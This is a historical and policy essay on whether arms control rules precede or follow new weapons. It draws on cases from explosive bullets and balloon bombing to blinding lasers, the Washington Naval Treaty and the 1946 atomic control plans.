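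The leader's original choice may have been sensible given what it knew. Suppose that three in four rivals are far behind, with a 10 percent chance of catching up, and one in four is close, with a 90 percent chance. A leader that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces will estimate the chance at 30 percent and develop the weapon every time. If it could tell, it would seek a ban with the close rival, and if that rival agreed, the leader's average payoff would rise from 5.5 to about 6.4.

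If the close rival has the same preferences, it would also rather have a ban than share the weapon, so it has a reason to reveal its progress. But it could easily fake a claim of progress, and proving the claim might give away the technology. Coe and Vaynman found much the same problem with inspections.

In Canfil's explanation for late rules, unlike in the Collingridge dilemma, leaders may know well enough what the technology will do but not how close the rival is. Competition then delays governance by encouraging secrecy. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that laboratories building the most capable AI can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. If Canfil is right, faster rule-making would not be enough, because a leader confident of keeping its lead would not want the rules.

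The Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow*, an earlier notice for a Harvard seminar by Canfil on this research, described anticipatory bans as "far more common than even arms control proponents have suggested". That description and the claim that early limits are unusual can both be true, because the notice compares early bans with what advocates expected, while the 2026 abstract compares them with the rest of arms control. To use invented numbers again, if advocates knew of 5 early bans and a researcher found 20 among 200 agreements, early bans would be four times as common as advocates thought but only a tenth of the total. In an interview with Udensiva-Brenner (2019), in *Student Spotlight*, Canfil had already said that negotiators in most cases were reacting to a disruptive technology.

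The explanation did change. In the seminar version, leaders know little about a new technology and hear from competing groups of advisers, some of whom urge development while others urge restraint. Leaders who are pessimistic about future security use early bans as a hedge. The scope may have changed too. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) cites an April 2024 draft whose subtitle refers to "arms control" for "military technologies", while the current version's subtitle refers to "restrictions" on "emerging technologies". A broader category could include more early rules.

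In another example from the interview, whether governance or technology came first depends on what counts as a rule. An old customary rule, which predated both aircraft and satellites, held that whoever owned a piece of land owned the air above it. This hardly mattered until people could fly. States negotiated treaties after aircraft arrived and returned to the subject after Sputnik, the first satellite.

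### What the counts include

Canfil compiled data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and closely studied two cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. This is the most direct attempt to count early limits, but measuring how often states try to make them would also require a count of the technologies on which they made no early agreement.

Scharre and Lamberth's table of historical attempts at arms control runs from ancient prohibitions and the crossbow to land mines and cluster munitions. It includes failures, such as limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, as well as successes. They include unwritten understandings as well as treaties, and count arms control as successful if it restrains what states do, even for a limited time. Because the table lists only attempts, it omits weapons that nobody tried to restrict.

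*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. It sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult each other about concerns. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about 50, were at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

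Wan and colleagues consider agreements without oversight fragile. However, an agreement may lack formal oversight because its parties can watch each other well enough without it, as with the interwar limits on battleships. The classification is also open to question in places, since the article lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, while Coe and Vaynman treat the first round as relying on satellites. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so the 40 percent figure is best read as approximate.

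Even so, states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of these, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to mutual trust when both sides were highly vulnerable. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) instead emphasises uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest. States that had relied on informal understandings may then seek lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. Under either explanation, the date of an agreement would depend partly on politics unrelated to the age of the weapon.

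The data set for Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect, so it is better suited than a list of signed treaties to measuring how often proposals fail. But Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can also help manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development, and the results of such efforts might not appear in a count of limits.

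| Data | What they cover | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Canfil | Anticipatory agreements since 1850 | Early restraint without an agreement |
| Scharre and Lamberth | Historical attempts, both successful and failed | Weapons nobody tried to restrict |
| Wan and colleagues | 128 agreements, 1817–2021 | Negotiations that produced no agreement |
| Vaynman and Volpe | 24 weapons technologies | Weapons never put to operational use, and components such as computer chips |
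| Kreps | Agreements proposed since 1945 | Earlier proposals |

According to all of these sources, rivals rarely agree to limits. Only Canfil's data are organised around whether the agreement came before the technology, so the other sources offer much weaker evidence about which came first.

### Weapons never built and weapons never wanted

An early ban that works may leave historians little evidence, because a weapon that nobody builds leaves no battles, casualties or production records. Vaynman and Volpe include only weapons and platforms that states put to operational use. They checked their categories against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, so a weapon that nobody used may still appear as part of a broader technology, but otherwise it is left out.

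The effect on a count could be large. In a hypothetical case, states ban four of 20 possible weapons at an early stage. Two bans hold and nobody builds those weapons, while the other two fail. The remaining 16 weapons go into use without any early rule. A researcher who studies only weapons that saw use will find 18, including two whose early bans failed. The researcher might conclude that early bans never work, although half of them did.

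The opposite error is to credit a treaty with stopping a weapon that nobody wanted. States have banned weapons that leave fragments in the body that X-rays cannot detect, such as bullets that scatter glass. The glass makes wounds harder to treat but does not help an army win. According to Scharre and Lamberth, most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. They reject the claim that states never restrict useful weapons, but they rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want a ban.

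Other choices about what to include also affect the results. Vaynman and Volpe count limits that victors imposed on defeated states, which show more about what a strong state can demand than about what rivals will agree to. They exclude semiconductors and high-performance computers because these are not weapons in themselves. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, since they are widely used, hard to classify as military or civilian, and, in their assessment, not covered by any arms control agreement. Leaving them out makes the test fairer, but it means the results reveal little about rules for the hardware AI depends on.

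To tell whether a state had wanted the weapon it gave up, researchers need internal records, such as budgets, test results and requests from the armed forces. Counting more cases would not show this.

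## Weapons restricted before they were used

Case histories can supply some evidence about motives that treaty counts leave out. In *A matter of time*, a 2025 article in *International Affairs*, Neil Renic and Sarah Percy used them to ask whether it helps to regulate a weapon before it has been used much in war. They studied explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. By their account, there have been surprisingly few early attempts at regulation, and they chose these three because they differ in period, type of weapon and perceived success. The cases help trace how early rules arise and what happens to them, but they cannot show how often states regulate early, which Canfil's data set is meant to measure. They also leave out weapons that no government tried to restrict in advance.

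Renic and Percy conclude that early rules are worth making even when they fail, because later lawmakers build on them. In their account, every weapons rule is a contest between military usefulness and moral objection, and acting before a weapon is used affects both. Campaigners have no victims to point to, so they compare the new weapon with one that people already condemn. Officers have no record of how the weapon performs in battle, so they may badly overrate or underrate it.

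Preventive arms control means restricting a military technology before any state has gained a significant advantage from it. In its fullest form, it would halt research and development, but the historical rules are less restrictive.

### Bullets, 1863 to 1907

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, to be used for blowing up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on soft ones, such as a human body. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country gain an advantage from it, so it proposed an international ban. By then Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria had also developed explosive bullets, and hunters had been firing them at large game since the 1820s.

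Prussia wanted the talks to cover other weapons. Britain objected because it had a small army and relied on industry and invention to make up the difference. The delegates settled on a narrow rule. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, dated 11 December 1868, committed the parties to give up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that exempted artillery shells. The parties also condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", and agreed to return to the subject as science improved their armies' weapons.

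The ban on explosive bullets applied only to wars between its parties, and it lapsed if an outsider joined the fighting. Britain had insisted on this condition. The Geneva Convention of 1864, on the care of wounded soldiers, had no such condition. Nearly all of the 19 parties to the ban were European, so Britain remained free to use the bullets in its colonial wars. If governments had thought the bullets were cruel but had no military value, they would have had little reason to keep them for use against everyone else.

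In the 1890s, British soldiers in India complained that their new small-calibre rifle rounds did not stop a determined attacker. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that spread on impact. When members of Parliament asked in 1898 whether this broke the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets, the government replied that the bullet did not explode. It found it harder to answer the charge that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. In 1899, delegates at The Hague also compared the bullet with those covered by the declaration, and they banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. Britain did not join the ban until 1907, when concern for its reputation outweighed some officers' objections.

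Britain's delegate in 1899, Major General Sir John Ardagh, defended the expanding bullet as necessary in colonial war, where, he said, a wounded "savage" kept charging. But the new ban also applied only between its parties, so it would not have affected colonial wars. Ardagh later wrote that he would have accepted the ban if he had been sure the standard British bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare". Britain evidently wanted to keep expanding bullets for use in Europe too.

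Explosive bullets were developed, then restricted, and never came into general use, although there were accusations of violations in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and the Boer War of 1880–81. Expanding bullets were specifically banned only after Britain had put them into service, but critics could already cite an older rule against them. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, still names the 1868 and 1899 declarations as the two treaties that specifically regulate bullets.

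### Bombing from the air, 1899 to 1923

The Hague conference of 1899 also produced a five-year ban on bombing from the air. In *Declaration (IV,1)*, the parties agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". Britain refused to join. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes that armies had used balloons on a small scale in earlier wars. Nobody had yet flown an aeroplane. Delegates chose five years because they expected steerable airships to make bombing more accurate soon, and they wanted to reconsider the question then.

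The original ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons expired on 4 September 1905, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, a Dutch government record of the parties. Governments therefore had no ban in force to extend when they met again at The Hague two years later. The *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) revived the ban until the close of a third peace conference. France, Germany, Japan and Russia were among the earlier parties that did not ratify the renewal (Watts, 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). No third conference met, so the declaration is technically still in force, but it has had no significant effect on aerial bombing.

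In a less noticed step, the 1907 conference also amended the rules of land warfare to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase that covered aircraft without mentioning them. In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, concluded that war in the air should be lawful as long as it put civilians in no greater danger than war on land or at sea. That November, during Italy's war with Turkey, an aircraft carried out the first successful bombing. By 1918 every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

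A commission of jurists drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians or to destroy non-military private property. The major powers never adopted them. An American proposal to abolish bombers failed at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, partly because some governments feared that civil aircraft could be used as bombers. According to one legal scholar, states did not agree on a set of treaty rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

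The first rule came twelve years before the first bombing by aeroplane, and several years before aeroplanes existed. It is one of the clearest examples of a rule preceding the weapon it covered. But it did very little to restrain anyone, because it expired before any army had aircraft capable enough to need restricting.

### Blinding lasers, 1973 to 1995

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. States rejected the proposal when they negotiated the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Watts explains that states disagreed about whether blinding caused unnecessary suffering and feared that a ban might also affect the lasers armies use to measure distances and mark targets.

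*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's account of the successful campaign to ban these weapons. Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC became involved in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments knew nothing about such weapons and took them for science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts. One compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The experts could not agree on whether existing law already prohibited the weapons, but a large majority wanted a specific rule.

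Governments remained uninterested. Landmines were the reason they called the 1995 conference to review the convention, and lasers got onto the agenda only after persistent pressure from Sweden. Because there were no victims of laser weapons to show, the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas on the cover. In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed one.

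That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair. The sales leaflet said that one of its main uses was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser was also close to production. Doswald-Beck thinks this news helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the weapons as a distant prospect. The timing fits the "viability window" in Renic's ICRC post, but Renic used lasers to illustrate the idea, so the case is not independent support for it.

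Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) shows that the ban came late in the weapon's development. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. It had also sent two types of laser weapon to the 1991 Gulf War without using them. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in July. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for 50 rifle-mounted lasers, which the army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet, and it planned to buy about 2,500. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. States adopted the protocol on 13 October.

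The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers only if they are designed to permanently blind "unenhanced vision", the phrase in Perry's statement. Human Rights Watch had already complained that this wording seemed to protect every existing American programme. The rifle-mounted laser was officially a weapon against optical equipment, but binoculars would concentrate its beam on the eye of anyone looking through them. According to Doswald-Beck, a few states closest to the issue settled the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it as the only possible compromise. The ban came before the weapons were in general use, but its definition followed distinctions that a leading developer had already made about its own weapons. Renic and Percy report that the Pentagon nonetheless cancelled its research programme during that change of policy.

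The claim that nobody had used the weapon is also open to doubt. The ICRC called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield, in a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). But Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that the ICRC itself considered an American soldier one of the first known victims. The soldier was looking through a rangefinder during the Gulf War when a flash came from an Iraqi bunker. According to Human Rights Watch, American military medical intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War. If these reports are right, the weapon had already been used, though not widely, when it was banned.

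### Weather weapons, and what "before use" leaves out

Between 1967 and 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to prolong the rains and wash out enemy supply routes. A convention that opened for signature in 1977 prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It came after cloud seeding had been used in war, but before anyone could cause earthquakes or steer hurricanes as weapons, which it also covers.

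The United States did serious research on weapons of this kind and then stopped. Canfil (2024), in *Can they control the weather?*, attributes the decision to American officials' fear of opening a "Pandora's box" that might fall into the wrong hands, and rejects the common assumption that the weapons proved impossible.

| Rule | What already existed | What the rule restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Military versions in several countries | Use in wars between parties |
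| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Bullets in British service | Use in wars between parties |
| Bombing from the air, 1899 | Balloons, with better airships expected | Use in wars between parties, for five years |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Cloud seeding, which one state had used in war | Hostile use above a threshold of harm |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, one on order and another on sale | Use and transfer |

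None of these rules prohibited research or development, and someone had built at least a crude version of each weapon before it was restricted. The rules are good evidence against the claim that regulation follows deployment, but poor evidence that governance comes before development. The aeroplane is the partial exception, because the words "other new methods" might have covered it before it was invented.

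The 2025 article defines early regulation more loosely than Renic's 2020 scale did. It counts a rule as ex ante if nobody has yet used the weapon extensively, while the 2020 scale put weapons in limited use in a separate middle category. The looser definition is defensible, since it is often impossible to establish when someone first used a weapon, but it makes early regulation look more common. On the 2020 scale, lasers might well belong in the middle category.

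### Did states give up anything useful?

Sceptics explain the successes by arguing that early bans work on weapons that armies can do without. Scharre and Lamberth found this pattern in arms control generally, and Watts develops the same argument about the laws of war. Watts compares "regulation-tolerant" weapons, which states readily agree to restrict, with "regulation-resistant" ones, and thinks effectiveness may be the most important difference between them.

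In this account, a weapon is effective if it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot, as flamethrowers reach soldiers in bunkers, or if it decides wars, as nuclear weapons did in 1945. Watts argues that states have been especially reluctant to restrict new means of reaching the enemy, citing the balloon ban as an example. A blinding laser, by contrast, needs a clear line of sight and hits little that a rifle could not. Watts suggests that states may have decided this small advantage did not justify blinding people.

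Weapons are also easier to ban if they cause wounds that field hospitals cannot treat or have a bad public reputation. States accept limits somewhat more readily before they have deployed a weapon, but Watts calls the connection tenuous, because a state is unlikely to deploy a weapon that plainly breaks the law. New weapons are not reliably easier to restrict. Governments accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons, but resisted them on nuclear weapons and submarines.

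The evidence that blinding lasers had little military value is fairly good. People working on the American programmes persuaded Human Rights Watch that the weapons would add little to what an army could do in a major battle. Human Rights Watch had reason to welcome that answer because it was campaigning for a ban, and the US Army was planning a $275 million programme at the time. But after two decades of research, no country was known to have fielded the weapons in significant numbers. Inferring low value from lack of use can be circular, however, because any weapon that states abandon early will have no record of success.

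Britain's record on aerial bombing complicates the objection. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of the British Army, urged the country to explore dropping bombs from balloons, because better weapons could make up for small numbers. Britain stayed out of that year's ban. By 1907 it feared that rivals' aircraft would undermine the navy on which its security depended, so it supported extending the ban, and it ratified the extension in November 1909. It was still leading efforts to prohibit bombing in the early 1930s. For Renic and Percy, this shows that a weapon's high expected value can create support for an early rule as well as opposition to one.

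The ban did not have enough support in 1907. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing it, largely because they were ahead in aeronautics. Watts calls weapons of this kind "disruptive" because they threaten whichever states benefit from the existing technology. Those states repeatedly try to outlaw them, from the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow to British efforts against the submarine, and nearly always fail. Britain's change of position therefore refutes the claim that nobody will support a ban on a powerful weapon, but not the claim that such bans fail.

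Expanding bullets are a better counterexample. Britain valued them enough to defend them alone against the other European powers, some of which supported the ban because it would deprive Britain of an advantage. Eight years later Britain accepted the ban, which has lasted. The example holds even if British officers were wrong to believe in the bullet, because governments decide based on what they believe.

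Fear that rivals would acquire the weapon also helped bring about restrictions on blinding lasers. In *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch describes an argument from the ICRC's expert meetings that richer countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. In its view, this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. The forecast depended on lasers becoming cheap. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, while the American model was expected to cost between $85,000 and $100,000. For the argument to persuade them, however, armed forces only had to find it plausible that lasers would become cheap. Low military value and fear of proliferation probably worked together, since a state gives up a short lead more easily when the weapon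 adds little. Renic and Percy say that early bans work best against weapons that have low military value and strongly offend existing norms.

### Failed rules as templates

Renic and Percy think people should judge an early rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what later lawmakers built from it, which would make even the balloon ban worthwhile.

The claim that early restrictions helped later ones is strongest for bullets. The three Hague declarations of 1899, on balloons, gas and expanding bullets, all refer to the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration in their preambles, and delegates cited it against Britain. But the 1868 rule largely succeeded on its own terms, so it shows that successful rules serve as templates. The gas declaration is a better example of a failed rule that proved useful later, because states broke it in the First World War and then built on it in 1925.

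The failed rules on air warfare never quite disappeared from legal argument. France justified its 1915 bombing of German factories by saying that they made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated those rules as customary law in a case about the atomic bombs. But the rules did not prevent the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and the 1977 treaty came 78 years after the balloon ban.

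It is also doubtful that the balloon ban was the template. Watts observes that regulation shifted from restricting aircraft to restricting what they could attack. The 1907 rule on undefended towns, which extended a principle for ground armies to aircraft, is a closer precedent for that approach. Lawyers might have made the same extension even without the balloon ban. An experiment has tested whether lawyers apply old rules to new weapons.

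An early rule can also do harm. *Humanitarian Calculus*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation on weapons bans between 1868 and 1925, finds that the ban on dum-dum bullets gave both sides material for propaganda in the First World War. Because the bullets were illegal as well as cruel, accusations of using them were especially damaging and contributed to escalation. The rule still survived the war, as Renic and Percy would expect.

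The claim about templates is hard to refute because a failed rule could inspire a successful one at any later date. Renic and Percy also make two claims that are easier to test, that early efforts "almost always" have some value and that weapons, once regulated, rarely become unregulated. The crossbow is a counterexample, since the Church's ban failed and no later law of war adopted it. The balloon ban is arguably another, because it lapsed for two years and most of the leading air powers never accepted its renewal.

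A stronger test would compare similar weapons with and without a failed early rule. The claim would be weaker if weapons without one acquired equally strict rules just as quickly, or if records showed that negotiators ignored the earlier text or cited its failure as a reason not to try again. Landmines and cluster munitions already suggest that strict rules don't require an early ban. Armies had deployed both in large numbers before campaigns against them began in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and many states have since banned them by treaty. Campaigners could still draw on general principles against indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering, and the 1868 declaration was the first treaty to state the principle against unnecessary suffering. To separate the effect of a failed ban from the effect of these principles, researchers would have to trace particular phrases and arguments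 from one set of negotiations to the next. Renic and Percy expect the stalled talks on autonomous weapons to leave behind language and arguments that later negotiators can use, and later drafts could show whether they do.

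## Agreements made in the middle of a rivalry

When governments negotiated over battleships in 1921, atomic bombs in 1946 and nuclear missiles in 1969, at least one of them already had the weapon in service. They negotiated because they were competing, so these cases fit the view that governance follows from development. But when the talks produced a rule, rivals designed their next weapons around it, so a rule made in response to one weapon could still precede the development of another.

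### Three purposes of arms control

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that what people want from arms control depends on what they think causes war. It distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different theory of what causes war.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What an agreement should do | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers, armed forces and a culture that favours war | Cut arsenals and weaken the groups that promote them | Until larger cuts replace it |
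| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Limit those weapons and permit defensive ones | Permanently |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states militarily ahead | As long as it is useful |

In nuclear strategy, the certainty of retaliation is supposed to keep relations stable by deterring each side from attacking. A missile shield therefore counts as a dangerous weapon, because a state that expected to survive retaliation might be more willing to attack.

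States pursuing an advantage compete through governance. A state can seek stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or equal limits on a technology in which the rival is stronger. It can also use an agreement to postpone a contest until it is better prepared, or to move the contest into a field where it leads.

A signed limit is poor evidence that rivals have stopped competing, because a rival may have other reasons to sign. Maurer gives four possible reasons. Negotiators may deceive the rival, or its leader may need a diplomatic success at home. The two sides may gain different advantages from the same text. They may also disagree about the future, so that each expects the agreement to favor it. In practice, most successful agreements serve several purposes, because leaders need support from officials who want different things.

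### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than 50 new major warships, which would have taken the American fleet past the British one. But the United States fell into recession, and voters in several countries blamed the pre-war arms races for the war. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, called a conference in Washington, and Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, consider money the most important motive for it. The American delegation proposed an immediate halt to construction. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, this set the battle fleets at about half the size that the US Navy's advisory board had wanted, and the board protested in vain.

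Five powers signed the agreement on 6 February 1922. The official text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gives these totals for each fleet, in tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

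The treaty also limited individual ships. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years. Other surface warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. Maurer cites this as an example of rivals gaining different advantages, since the Americans had more battleships but Japan was safer in its own region. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, similarly reasoned that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat.

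Shipbuilders soon treated the limits as specifications. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons and built the two smaller ships the treaty allowed, *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Their designers put all the main guns in front of the bridge, which shortened the area that needed heavy armour and kept the ships within 35,000 tons. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) traces the treaty's cruiser ceiling to the British *Hawkins* class, and notes that the ceiling then became the standard for new "treaty cruisers". The definition of the limit was therefore a consequence of ships already in service, and the limit then became a precursor to new designs.

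The first treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers could still compete to build more of them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to set a limit, and the powers did not agree on cruiser totals until they signed a second treaty, in London, in 1930.

### Battlecruiser hulls and aircraft carriers

The Washington treaty came late in the history of the battleship but early in that of the aircraft carrier. Navies had only a handful of carriers, and the treaty classed all of them as experimental, so they could be replaced at any age. It limited new carriers to 27,000 tons but, "in order to effect economy", let each navy convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The United States converted the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

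Somogyi and Blanton credit these clauses with a significant role in the rise of the carrier. Navies had nearly used up their battleship allowance but had hardly touched their carrier allowance. Pearlman (2010), reviewing John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, accepts the book's larger argument that the treaty stopped battleship construction but left the US Navy stronger by 1941.

Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, is more cautious. Without the treaty, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have entered service as battlecruisers. Van Tol finds no compelling evidence that the United States would have built more carriers without the limits, especially as defence spending was unpopular. A continued race with Britain might have shifted money from carriers to battleships, in which case the treaty helped carrier development by ending the race rather than through its carrier clauses.

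Van Tol puts more weight on how the US Navy learned to use carriers. Officers at the Naval War College ran war games of carrier battles and concluded that the number of aircraft in the air mattered most. In 1925 the navy gave command of its first carrier, *Langley*, to Captain Joseph Reeves, who had run the college's tactics department. Reeves worked out how to launch and land more planes. A separate Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921, gave pilots a career and paid for better engines and for the arresting gear that stops planes on a carrier's deck. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, places the decisive learning later, arguing that the navy still thought of carriers mainly as support for battleships in 1941 and developed tactics for large groups of them only after heavy losses in 1942.

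A comparison with Britain supports these explanations. Britain had the same carrier allowance as the United States and began with more experience, but it fell behind, so the treaty alone cannot explain American success. The Royal Air Force controlled naval aircraft and cared more about strategic bombing, and the Royal Navy could not afford to replace its early carriers.

The limits may even have led the US Navy towards a poor design. Its two converted carriers used 66,000 tons of its allowance and left 69,000, enough for five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. In 1927 a navy board recommended building five of about that size. The navy built one, *Ranger*, found it unsatisfactory, and moved to larger ships.

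The treaty therefore explains the conversions very well but only partly explains the rise of carrier warfare. The conversions are still the clearest example in this history of a rule changing what kind of weapon was built, because engineers completed the ships as a different type from the one they had started.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then began building two carriers, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, which Somogyi and Blanton consider better balanced because their designers were free of treaty tonnage limits. Historians often call the treaty a failure because a world war followed. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) objects that this expects too much of an agreement about warships and argues, drawing on John Jordan's *Warships After Washington*, that the treaty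 achieved its limited aims.

### The atomic bomb, 1946

People proposed controlling the atomic bomb before it existed. In July 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Franklin Roosevelt of an arms race and urged him to approach the Soviet Union about international control. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces these ideas from private memoranda to official policy. Governments began to negotiate only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

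The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. The group thought inspectors could never reliably tell peaceful atomic work from military work, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. National power stations would receive "denatured" fuel, mixed to make it hard to use in a weapon. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that denaturing was impractical.

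Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, revised the plan. He presented his version on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Baruch Plan left mining to private companies, provided for swift punishment of violators and removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters. Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be war, which no veto could prevent.

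The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with information about its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both first. The Soviet counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days after Baruch's speech, reversed the order. States would destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each state would punish violations under its own law. Both plans called for disarmament, but either would have given the country that proposed it an advantage in the meantime.

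In December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by the middle of that year both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Neither had slowed its weapons programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

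An agreement in 1946 would have come after the American bomb but before the Soviet one. Canfil's theory, that a leader rejects limits while it thinks its lead is long, fits the American side fairly well. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb. Secrecy was only part of the reason Americans overestimated their lead. Bush and Conant had told the government in 1944 that a lead might last only four years, which turned out to be about right, but many officials did not believe it because they underrated Soviet engineers and thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium.

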